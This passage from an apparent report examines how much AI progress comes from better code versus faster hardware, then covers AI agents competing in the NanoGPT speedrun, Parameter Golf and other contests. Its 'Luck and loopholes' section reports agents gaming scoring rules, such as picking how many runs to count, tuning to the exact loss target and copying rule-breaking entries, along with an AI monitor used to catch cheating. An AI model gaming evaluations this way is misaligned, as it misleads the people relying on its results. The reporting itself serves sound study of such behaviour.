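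The most direct way to check a trend is to run old and new models on the same fresh test. A harder test will lower all the scores, but new models that have really improved should still do better than the old ones. This requires the old models to remain available. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models on Arena had almost stopped appearing in votes without any announcement, while Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. Arena now lists every model it retires, but a retired model still can't appear in new comparisons.

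## Separating better code from faster hardware

Rerunning old AI models on a fresh test shows how much newer ones have improved, but not why. A record curve, which plots the best score so far against time, rises when programmers write better code, but also when computers get faster, entrants spend more on computing or more people work on the problem. The cleanest way to separate code from hardware is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

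### Why the answer depends on the direction

Suppose two chess programs gain strength with the logarithm of their computing power C, where C = 1 for an old machine, and their Elo ratings are

$$R_{\text{old}} = 2000 + 200\log_{10} C, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = 2100 + 300\log_{10} C$$

On a new machine that is 1,000 times as fast, both improve, but the new program improves more.

| | Old machine | New machine |
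|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| New program | 2,100 | 3,000 |

The old program had a rating of 2,000 on the old machine. The new program can reach that rating with 46% of the old machine's power, so by this measure better code has cut the computing needed by a factor of about 2.2. But the old program would need 100 times the new machine's power to reach 3,000, the new program's rating on that machine, so at that level the factor is 100. Both figures are correct because the new program's advantage grows with the power of the machine, as one would expect if its programmers designed it for powerful ones.

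The order of the upgrades also affects how much credit each one gets. If the owner buys the new machine first, hardware adds 600 points and code then adds 400. If she installs the new program first, code adds 100 points and hardware adds 900.

### Early estimates

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, concluded that gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would mean that algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the total improvement. She generally estimated the algorithmic gains by subtracting hardware's approximate contribution from the overall improvement.

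| Field | Progress | Hardware's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (SAT) | 5–15% a year in competitions | – |
| Chess and Go | Chess: about 50 Elo points a year; Go: about one handicap stone a year | Roughly half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Varied | Roughly half |
| Operations research | Some programs doubled in speed each year | None, where tests used the same modern hardware |
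| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | Not separated |

Subtraction assumes that hardware and code contribute independently, which the example above shows can be badly wrong. Grace also warned that the physics and operations research cases had drawn attention partly because they had improved so much.

Statistical studies also have trouble separating the effects of better code and faster computers, because both improved over the same decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess, enough to score about 80% against the weaker program, and 246 points in Go. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but that share can include improvements that came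 from programmers.

### Rerunning old chess programs

In 2020 the forum user hippke limited how many positions the chess engine Stockfish 8 could examine and played it against faster copies of itself and older engines. The resulting post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimates that Stockfish 8 could have matched world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a desktop computer from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in 1997.

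In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to answer that question with two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine would run on its original hardware, and the tester would find how little computing the new engine needed to beat it. In the second, the new engine would run on modern hardware, and the tester would find how much computing the old engine needed to compete. The first match measures improvement on the task the old programmers faced, while the second also includes the benefit of adapting to bigger machines.

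hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. A check starting from a fixed speed for Stockfish 3 gave a factor of about 27, but it consisted of only ten games. These figures don't settle Christiano's question, because both tests used fast games and may have compared the engines at much the same level of play.

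Over a longer period the factor was much larger. Rebel 6, a strong engine of the mid-1990s, needed 21 seconds per move to match Stockfish 13 at 0.026 seconds per move on the same laptop, a factor of about 800. At equal speeds on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest.

From that match, hippke estimated Rebel's rating on modern hardware at 2,689, up from 2,415 on a 1990s Pentium computer. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630, so hardware accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between the old and new systems, or 23%. By the same method, hardware accounted for about half of the gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 on an independent rating list. hippke attributed the difference to each doubling of speed adding fewer points than the last, which shrinks hardware's share over longer periods.

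But these percentages all come from upgrading the hardware first. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a recent computer and 2,850 on the 1994 one. Upgrading the program first adds roughly 435 points to Rebel's 2,415, and upgrading the hardware then adds another 550, so code's share of the gain is 44% instead of 77%. This is only a rough check, because the ratings come from different tests and Stockfish 8 is older than Stockfish 13.

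Rebel's results also suggest that Thompson and colleagues' figure overstates how much faster hardware helps on its own. Rebel gained 274 points from about 200 times as much computing, or 119 points per tenfold increase, roughly half their figure of 242. Part of the gap may exist because Rebel's author never designed it for such fast machines.

Hippke's graphs compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 world champion. Christiano concluded from them that modern code could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than 1,000 times. By that standard, hardware had improved more. But he thought code mattered far more for reaching the level of a 2015 engine, because nobody could scale up the old programs enough.

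He chose Stockfish 8 partly because it had no neural network. Stockfish 13 has a network that its developers trained on modern computers, and it keeps that advantage even when it runs on an old computer, so its factor of 800 attributes to code some gains that came from hardware. Even hand-written improvements to Stockfish depended on test games played on volunteers' computers.

### The SAT time leap

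A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Given "A or B" and "not A or C", for example, it could set B and C to true. Companies use solvers on industrial problems with huge numbers of such conditions, and programmers have compared solvers in regular competitions since 2002.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, with three new ones, from 2016 and 2019, on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

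| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Both groups would solve 124 problems if each problem went to the group's best solver for it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

The table also shows how much the gains from code and hardware depended on each other. Faster hardware alone added 27 problems and better code alone added 41, which sum to 68. Upgrading both added 138, so about half of the improvement appeared only when new code ran on new hardware. Code's share of the improvement is therefore 30% if the code upgrade is counted first and 80% if the hardware upgrade is.

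MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 competition, is the clearest case of a program suited to modern machines. It solved 195 problems on the new computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily to modern hardware.

The choice of problems probably affected the result. Some recent competition problems were too large for the 1999 computer, so the researchers used an older set. Larger problems might have given the new solvers a bigger advantage. The researchers also ran modern operating systems and compilers on both computers because they couldn't get the old ones to work.

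### Robot soccer under fixed rules

RoboCup's two-dimensional league allows a simpler comparison, because programs from different years can play each other on the same computers. The simulator was stable from 2003 to 2007, and the organisers froze it again from 2010. In *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt took the top four teams of each year from 2010 to 2015. Each of these 24 programs played every other at least 50 times, more than 17,000 matches in total. They then compared the results with an earlier study of 2003 to 2007.

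| Year of the period | Matches won, 2003–07 | Matches won, 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 21% |
| Second | 22% | 32% |
| Third | 49% | 36% |
| Fourth | 67% | 41% |
| Fifth | 72% | 56% |
| Sixth | – | 57% |

*Share of matches that each year's top teams won against top teams from the other years of the same period.*

Teams improved more slowly from 2010 to 2014 than from 2003 to 2007. In the earlier period, average goals scored rose by a factor of 3.3 and average goals conceded fell by a factor of 8.6. In the later period, the factors were 1.8 and 2.6. The 2015 teams were no better than the 2014 teams, taking 50.3% of the points in matches between them.

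A typical program kept losing strength relative to the newest teams, by 10–20% each year. This suggests that teams were not just learning to beat the latest champions. If they had been, much older programs should have started doing better again, because nobody was preparing for them any more.

Because the hardware was the same for every team, these gains came from the programs. The results don't show how much computing or labour the gains required. The second period also began at a higher level, which may have left less room for improvement, so the slower progress is weak evidence against shared code, even though most teams in the league had adopted the agent2d base by 2016.

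### Estimates for language models

For language models, researchers usually measure how much less computing each year's methods need to reach the same ability. They have made most estimates by comparing published models:

- *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to systems released between 2012 and 2023.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put scores from many benchmarks on one scale.
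- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least computing that any model had needed to reach each level of ability.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the fall in hardware prices.

| Source | Computing measured | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
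| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly training | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Mostly training | About 60× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running the model | About 3× |

The ranges for the first two come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Anson Ho, who worked on both estimates. They are wide because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used, and a single pair of models can distort a trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing power in training. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million.

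Ho also accepts a criticism of his 2024 estimate by another researcher, Parker Whitfill. The estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If laboratories with better methods also use more computing, the calculation can attribute the effect of one to the other, and the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. In 2026, Ho guessed that the rate was 10× a year, including improvements made after a model's initial training, with an 80% chance that it was between 2× and 50×.

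Two of the estimates in the table are about 3×, and researchers disagree about whether the match is a coincidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines training and running costs partly because the figures agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence because running costs fell mostly through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The second view seems more convincing, since distillation can make a model cheaper to run without making the larger model cheaper to train.

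The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains at 2–6× a year and growth in the computing used to train the largest models at about 5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency has therefore grown 43% to 111% as fast as computing. This is close to Grace's range for other fields, but the growth in computing comes from greater spending as well as faster chips.

### A few changes that need large scale

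Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started with a small modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time. Most had reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

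The gap between the two types of network grew with scale. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for the old method and C⁻ᵇ for the new one. The efficiency gain at computing level C is then

$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

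where k is a constant. If a is 70% of b, every tenfold increase in computing doubles the gain, even if nobody invents anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the scale of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two made up 88% of the gain. For someone training a small model, a decade of better methods might have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

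They also found that the rate of progress depends on the starting point, as it does for chess engines. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2×.

The estimate of the largest factor is also the least certain. Epoch AI points out that it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTM's results, and they ran no experiments on the quality of training data.

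Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect of data directly by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. This is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give.

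This doesn't really contradict Gundlach and colleagues. The 2019 design, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the biggest change they measured had happened before Patel and Han's comparison began. Patel and Han also trained only small models, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones. They think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

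### Did the tournaments cause the progress?

Even a perfect split between gains from code and gains from hardware wouldn't show why people wrote better code. SAT solvers improved a great deal during two decades of competitions, but companies wanted faster solvers anyway. Tournaments also tend to form around problems that are popular and easy to score, where progress may already be fast. A comparison with fields that have no tournaments would partly measure differences in popularity and ease of scoring.

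The choice of examples adds another bias. Grace found much faster progress on SAT in surveys that used problems chosen afterwards than in competitions. She also expected easily measured abilities to improve faster than others that people care about. A commenter on Christiano's question argued that chess may be biased in the other direction, because a problem can only have a long record of steady progress if no single breakthrough solved it.

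RoboCup's slower second period at least shows that a regular tournament with fixed rules doesn't guarantee a steady pace.

The TopCoder disclosure experiment is the closest to a causal test, because it randomly assigned which participants could read rivals' code. But all the participants were competing, so it doesn't show whether the contest itself helped.

A better test would start with many similar problems and randomly choose which ones get a public contest. The others would get the same amount of money through ordinary research grants. The organisers could also randomly choose which contests require open code. Each team would have the same computing budget for development, and the organisers would run every program on the same machines, using test cases that nobody had trained on. They would also record the hours worked and check whether the contests had drawn people away from the other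 problems.

Such a test would have to be large. Suppose the yearly improvement varies between problems with a standard deviation of σ, and a contest adds δ on average. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

problems. If σ is one doubling in speed and δ is half a doubling, that comes to 63 problems in each group. A funder that already planned to hold dozens of contests could do something cheaper by choosing their starting dates at random and comparing problems whose contests had begun with those still waiting. It would have to keep the dates secret, since researchers who knew a prize was coming might save their best ideas for it.

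## Contests in training language models, and AI agents as entrants

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, already meets some of the conditions for such a test. Every entry runs on the same kind of machine, and anyone can read the code behind every record. The speedrun has no comparison group, so it can't show that contests speed up research, but its records show in unusual detail where the gains came from. Since late 2025, some of the entrants have been AI agents.

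### The NanoGPT speedrun

Each entrant trains a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a held-back sample of web text falls to 3.28. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8%, as if the model were choosing between 27 equally likely tokens. Entrants may change the design of the network, the training schedule and the low-level code that runs on the chips. They usually start from the current record, as people did in the MATLAB contests.

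| Date | Record | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 32× |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | 35× |
| By late October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400× |

The loss varies a little each time someone trains the same model, so a single run that beats the target could be luck. Entrants have to repeat the training and show that the average loss beats the target by more than chance would explain. The company Prime Intellect used a similar rule in its tests of AI agents. According to its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the average of eight runs had to be below 3.27859. A method whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand tries, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 from run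 to run.

Timing also causes problems. The organisers changed how they measured time, which added almost four seconds to the 21st record even though its code stayed the same. Later, someone set a new record by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program runs on, which cut the time by 2.4%.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas, with help from an AI model. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted techniques contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas the entrants invented contributed 1.6. Most of the borrowing came early. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Progress was therefore fast in the speedrun's first year partly because entrants were catching up with research already done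 elsewhere.

METR also rated how hard each idea would have been to think of. Shallow and moderate ideas together accounted for a speedup of about 21 times out of the total of 31, and deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. This looks like the pattern of tweaks in the MATLAB contests. From January 2025 to April 2026, no single record cut the time by more than about 8%.

Then two large jumps came close together. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the first, a record that cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9 by bundling several changes, including a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. The second came from Brunborg, who went further in the same direction. While the H100s train the network, the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, look up which tokens followed the same sequence elsewhere in the training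 data. The network receives the most common ones as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On a logarithmic scale, this idea accounts for about 30% of the progress since 2024.

It isn't clear how much this improves a language model. The hints work because web text is repetitive. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that occur one to five times in the lookup table's 37 billion tokens, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. But if hints lower the loss from 4 to 0.1 on only 5% of tokens, the average falls by about 0.2. Brunborg notes that most of the gain came from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements, rather than from recalling famous books. A large model trained on thousands of copies of such phrases probably benefits much less from the table.

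### Muon and larger models

The speedrun's best-known product is Muon, which arrived with the third record. Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts the network's weights. The suggested adjustment to a matrix, or table, of weights is also a matrix, and a few strong directions usually dominate it. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal. If the adjustment is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths, Muon uses approximately UVᵀ.

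Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and repeats a short calculation that changes each strength σ as follows:

$$\sigma \leftarrow 3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5$$

After five rounds, a strength of 0.8 becomes about 1.12 and a strength of 0.05 becomes about 0.76. The ratio between the two falls from 16 to about 1.5, so the network also learns from the weaker direction.

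According to METR, the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since adopted Muon. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. Its developer, Moonshot, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW, the usual optimiser, to reach the same loss. Moonshot first had to rescale Muon's adjustments to the weights and add a term that keeps the weights small, and for Kimi K2 it added another fix to keep training stable.

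A group at Stanford, however, tuned AdamW just as carefully and found that the advantage of optimisers like Muon shrank as models grew, from about 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Muon clearly works in large models, but how much it saves there is uncertain. It is also the speedrun's biggest success, so we can infer little from it about how well the other 90 or so records would transfer.

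There is some evidence that other ideas carry over, at least to closely related programs. The speedrun started from code by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who also maintains nanochat, a program for training small chatbots. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he put the cost of matching the original GPT-2 at about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, and said that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in cost.

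The speedrun can also miss progress that appears only at large scale. METR cites two analyses estimating that computing efficiency has grown by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since GPT-2, close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured with small models. If new methods save more at larger scales, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also argues, a contest with a small, fixed model will underrate the most valuable methods and fully reward tricks that don't help larger models.

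### Parameter Golf and the ARC Prize

OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best language model they could, and the weights and code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score, in bits per byte, measured how compactly the model could encode the test text. OpenAI's sample program scored 1.2244, and the best entry on the tracker CodeSOTA scored 1.0565, about 14% lower. The best entry would shrink the text to about 13% of its original size, instead of 15%.

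More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions to Parameter Golf, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Rivals could read the submitted code on GitHub, and OpenAI reran every entry on the record leaderboard. The contest's sponsor supplied $1 million of computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* adds that top entrants could get a job interview. Entrants were therefore competing for reputation and a career, the incentives that seem to remain most effective when code is open.

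Copying made it hard to say who had invented what. One strong entry combined its own improvements with others from at least two earlier entries. OpenAI credits another entrant with introducing SmearGate and BigramHash, which give the model extra information about the previous token. The speedrun already had very similar features, so the ideas may well have come from there.

The ARC Prize, which Kaggle hosts, uses final disclosure. Only entrants who publish their code can win. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a program has to work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but kept its code private and gave up the prize, so the ARChitects won with 53.5%. The organisers switched to harder puzzles in 2025. NVARC won that year with 24%, using a system that built partly on what the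 ARChitects had published. In both years the grand prize required 85%, and nobody won it.

### The agent's cycle

The vast majority of Parameter Golf's entrants mentioned using AI agents. Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is a simple example of how such an agent works. The agent can edit only one file, the program that trains a small language model. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and checks the loss on held-out text. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen, and otherwise restores the old version and tries something else.

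Karpathy reported that an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which also worked on a larger model. Together, those changes cut the time nanochat needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent kept about 3% of the changes it tried, in the same range as the 1.5% for Stockfish 15. The cycle is much like Fishtest's, except that the agent that runs the tests also proposes the changes.

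### Agents on the speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce existing records, which is easier than setting new ones. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the program behind one record and had to reproduce the next. Some agents also received hints, ranging from an outline of the code to a research-paper-style description. Even the agents with hints struggled.

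By March 2026, though, four official records listed an AI agent as a co-author. METR rated the agents' ideas as shallow or moderate, like most human ideas from the same period. One of the agents, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. In June, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record by about 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post on Backlist (2026).

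Records show only the successes, not how many attempts failed or what they cost. To measure the cost, METR (2026) gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including computing costs, to improve the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. It estimated from interviews and the code that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% of improvement.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%. METR summarizes each result with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same gain. Below that budget, the agent would gain more. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if they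 needed $10,000. METR also left out people's computing costs and much of the time they spent thinking and chatting about ideas, so the comparison probably makes human work look cheaper than it was.

Prime Intellect used a second track of the speedrun, in which entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps and may change little besides the optimiser. In its August 2026 experiment, 18 models without internet access made 153 runs, starting from a method that took 3,290 steps. The best human entry took 2,600. Results for some of the models, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, are below.

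| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Experiments | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 811 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 292 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 427 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 963 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 185 | 8% |

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because the runs had different lengths and, for most models, Prime Intellect continued only the most promising of at least three runs. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of three runs would be about 40 steps better than an average one, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point.

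Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap here but gained only 1.5% in METR's test, and much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Prime Intellect's agents began with a basic method that they could improve with published techniques, whereas METR's began with a program that dozens of people had been improving for almost two years. An agent can apparently be very good at catching up with existing work and still add little to the frontier. In another test, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, agents working for 2.7 days without the internet recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months, according to Prime Intellect.

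### Agents in other contests

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, lets agents enter 75 past Kaggle contests and compares their scores with the human leaderboards. At first, the best agent did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of the contests. By January 2026, the agent ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4%. Winners of many of these contests had posted their methods online, so a model's training data may include descriptions of solutions.

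SATLUTION (2025), from Nvidia, is a clearer case of agents building on open code. Its agents started with solvers, each thousands of lines long, that people had published after the 2024 SAT competition. They changed the code, checked that the answers were still correct, measured the speed and kept what helped. In Nvidia's own tests, the resulting solvers beat the winners of the 2025 competition on that year's problems, though they were not entered in the competition. The agents depended on decades of human work that the competition's rules had made public.

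Live contests rule out memorised answers because the problems are new. In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second to a human, Przemysław Dębiak, in the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a ten-hour contest to find the best solution to one hard optimisation problem. In December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a shorter AtCoder contest of the same kind against about 800 people. Like the problems MathWorks used to set, these have a score that entrants can always improve. Agents do well on them partly because they can test many versions before time runs out.

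### Ideas get cheaper, tests don't

One of the speedrun's leading human contributors told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That contributor and another prolific entrant had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. In METR's agent runs, experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its setup was wasteful because each agent had 32 chips available at all times, so the exact share means little. It is still plausible that experiments make up a large share of the cost when agents compete, because an agent can write another version in minutes, but someone has to pay for the training run that tests it.

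Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in May, using some 14,000 chip-hours. In Parameter Golf, entrants sometimes made hundreds of submissions in a day, so OpenAI had to build an AI agent to decide which ones a person should review.

When testing limits progress, it helps to use tests carefully. In the August experiment, Prime Intellect found that the strongest models tested borderline ideas on three runs and used eight only when the odds justified it. They also went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 began to try pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. Weaker models dropped ideas after one bad run, or because of bugs in their own code.

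The agents also had to learn how noisy their test was. Prime Intellect gave them an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent checked it. In 42 runs, the agent found that repeating a training run with the same random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices) still gave a slightly different loss. This variation was much smaller than the difference between seeds, so agents could compare two methods with fewer training runs by using the same seed for both. Fishtest's paired games save effort in much the same way.

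Reasoning was a poor substitute for testing. Kimi K3 found new constants for Muon's calculation that made the strengths almost perfectly equal. When the agent trained a model with them, the loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890, even though the change had looked like an obvious improvement.

### Do agents search alike?

A thousand entrants who all use the same few AI models may behave more like a handful of independent entrants. Prime Intellect observed that almost all of its 18 models found the same winning ideas, none of them fundamentally new. In May it had required two agents to check that every idea was new, and under that rule neither could improve on the baseline.

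The same two agents did much better when they could read other people's code. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps when the human record was 2,990. A large part of its final method came from a public proposal called Contra-Muon, which it found only because someone restarted it and it checked the project's page again. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May, but only 3,234 in August without the internet. That comparison exaggerates the value of open code, because the August run was much shorter and nobody redirected it, while people stepped in about 100 times across both agents in May. Still, in May both agents mostly recombined what people had published, and they needed new human records to keep improving.

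Nobody seems to have measured how closely agents' entries resemble each other, as Miu and colleagues did for people's entries. MLE-bench offers indirect evidence. OpenAI's best early agent won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% with eight. If every attempt had had an independent 16.9% chance, the second figure would have been 77%. Some contests are harder than others, which would produce a gap even if the attempts had nothing in common. Either way, repeating the same agent helps much less than the number of attempts suggests.

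One possible remedy is to give agents different jobs. In MathWorks' *Agent vs. Agent*, an employee revived the MATLAB contest with four AI agents as the players. An Innovator tried to create something new, a Tweaker adjusted other players' entries, and the other two were a Speed Demon and an Analyst. Each kept notes as it played. All the code was open, as in the original contest, and scores improved over time. Because the project was a demonstration built in a few hours, it didn't include a comparison group of agents without roles, so nobody knows whether the Innovator found anything that four identical agents would have missed.

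### Luck and loopholes

More attempts also make it more likely that a worthless method will pass a test by luck. If an agent submits 100 worthless methods, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. An agent that simply keeps its best score is far more likely to be misled by luck. In METR's experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their final programs again.

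Some of the real gains were of doubtful value. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, most of them small changes to a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed ten changes by the two best models and would have accepted seven. One of the others had no effect, and two were tuned so closely to the target that he considered them brittle. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. That saves time in this contest, but someone who wants a good language model has no reason to stop training at that loss.

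Earlier agents in Prime Intellect's tests also abused the statistical rule by choosing how many runs to count. In August the company fixed the number of runs at eight and had another AI model inspect every run each hour. After hundreds of reports found no cheating, the company switched the inspector off. Either the newer models behaved better or the stricter rules left less to exploit.

In Parameter Golf, when an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and built on it. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened, and none of these tests compared agents with human entrants, who had also looked for loopholes in earlier contests. The tests show that agents exploit scoring rules, but not that they do so more often per attempt than people. Even the same rate would produce far more bad entries when each person can submit dozens of times as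 many.

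## What contest records tell forecasters of AI

In the roughly three months to June 2026, the NanoGPT speedrun record fell from 86 seconds to 77. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted about 65 seconds by late October. The record had reached 67.6 seconds when two entries in close succession cut it to 6.7, about a tenth of the forecast.

Forecasters of AI often extend curves like this. How well this works depends partly on the unit they plot and partly on whether the next improvement comes from the same people and methods as the earlier ones.

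### How the unit shapes the curve

An Elo rating has no upper limit, so the rating of a chess program that gains 50 points every year rises in a straight line. The program's score against a fixed opponent levels off as it nears 100%. If the two started level, the program would score 57% after one year, 95% after ten and 99.7% after twenty. It would gain 500 Elo points in each decade, but its score would rise by only five percentage points in the second.

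A benchmark is much like a fixed opponent. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard, and a model's odds of solving each task triple every year. If it starts at 10%, its scores over the next five years are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. Someone who saw only the early scores would think progress was speeding up, and someone who saw only the late ones would think it was coming to an end.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets around this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

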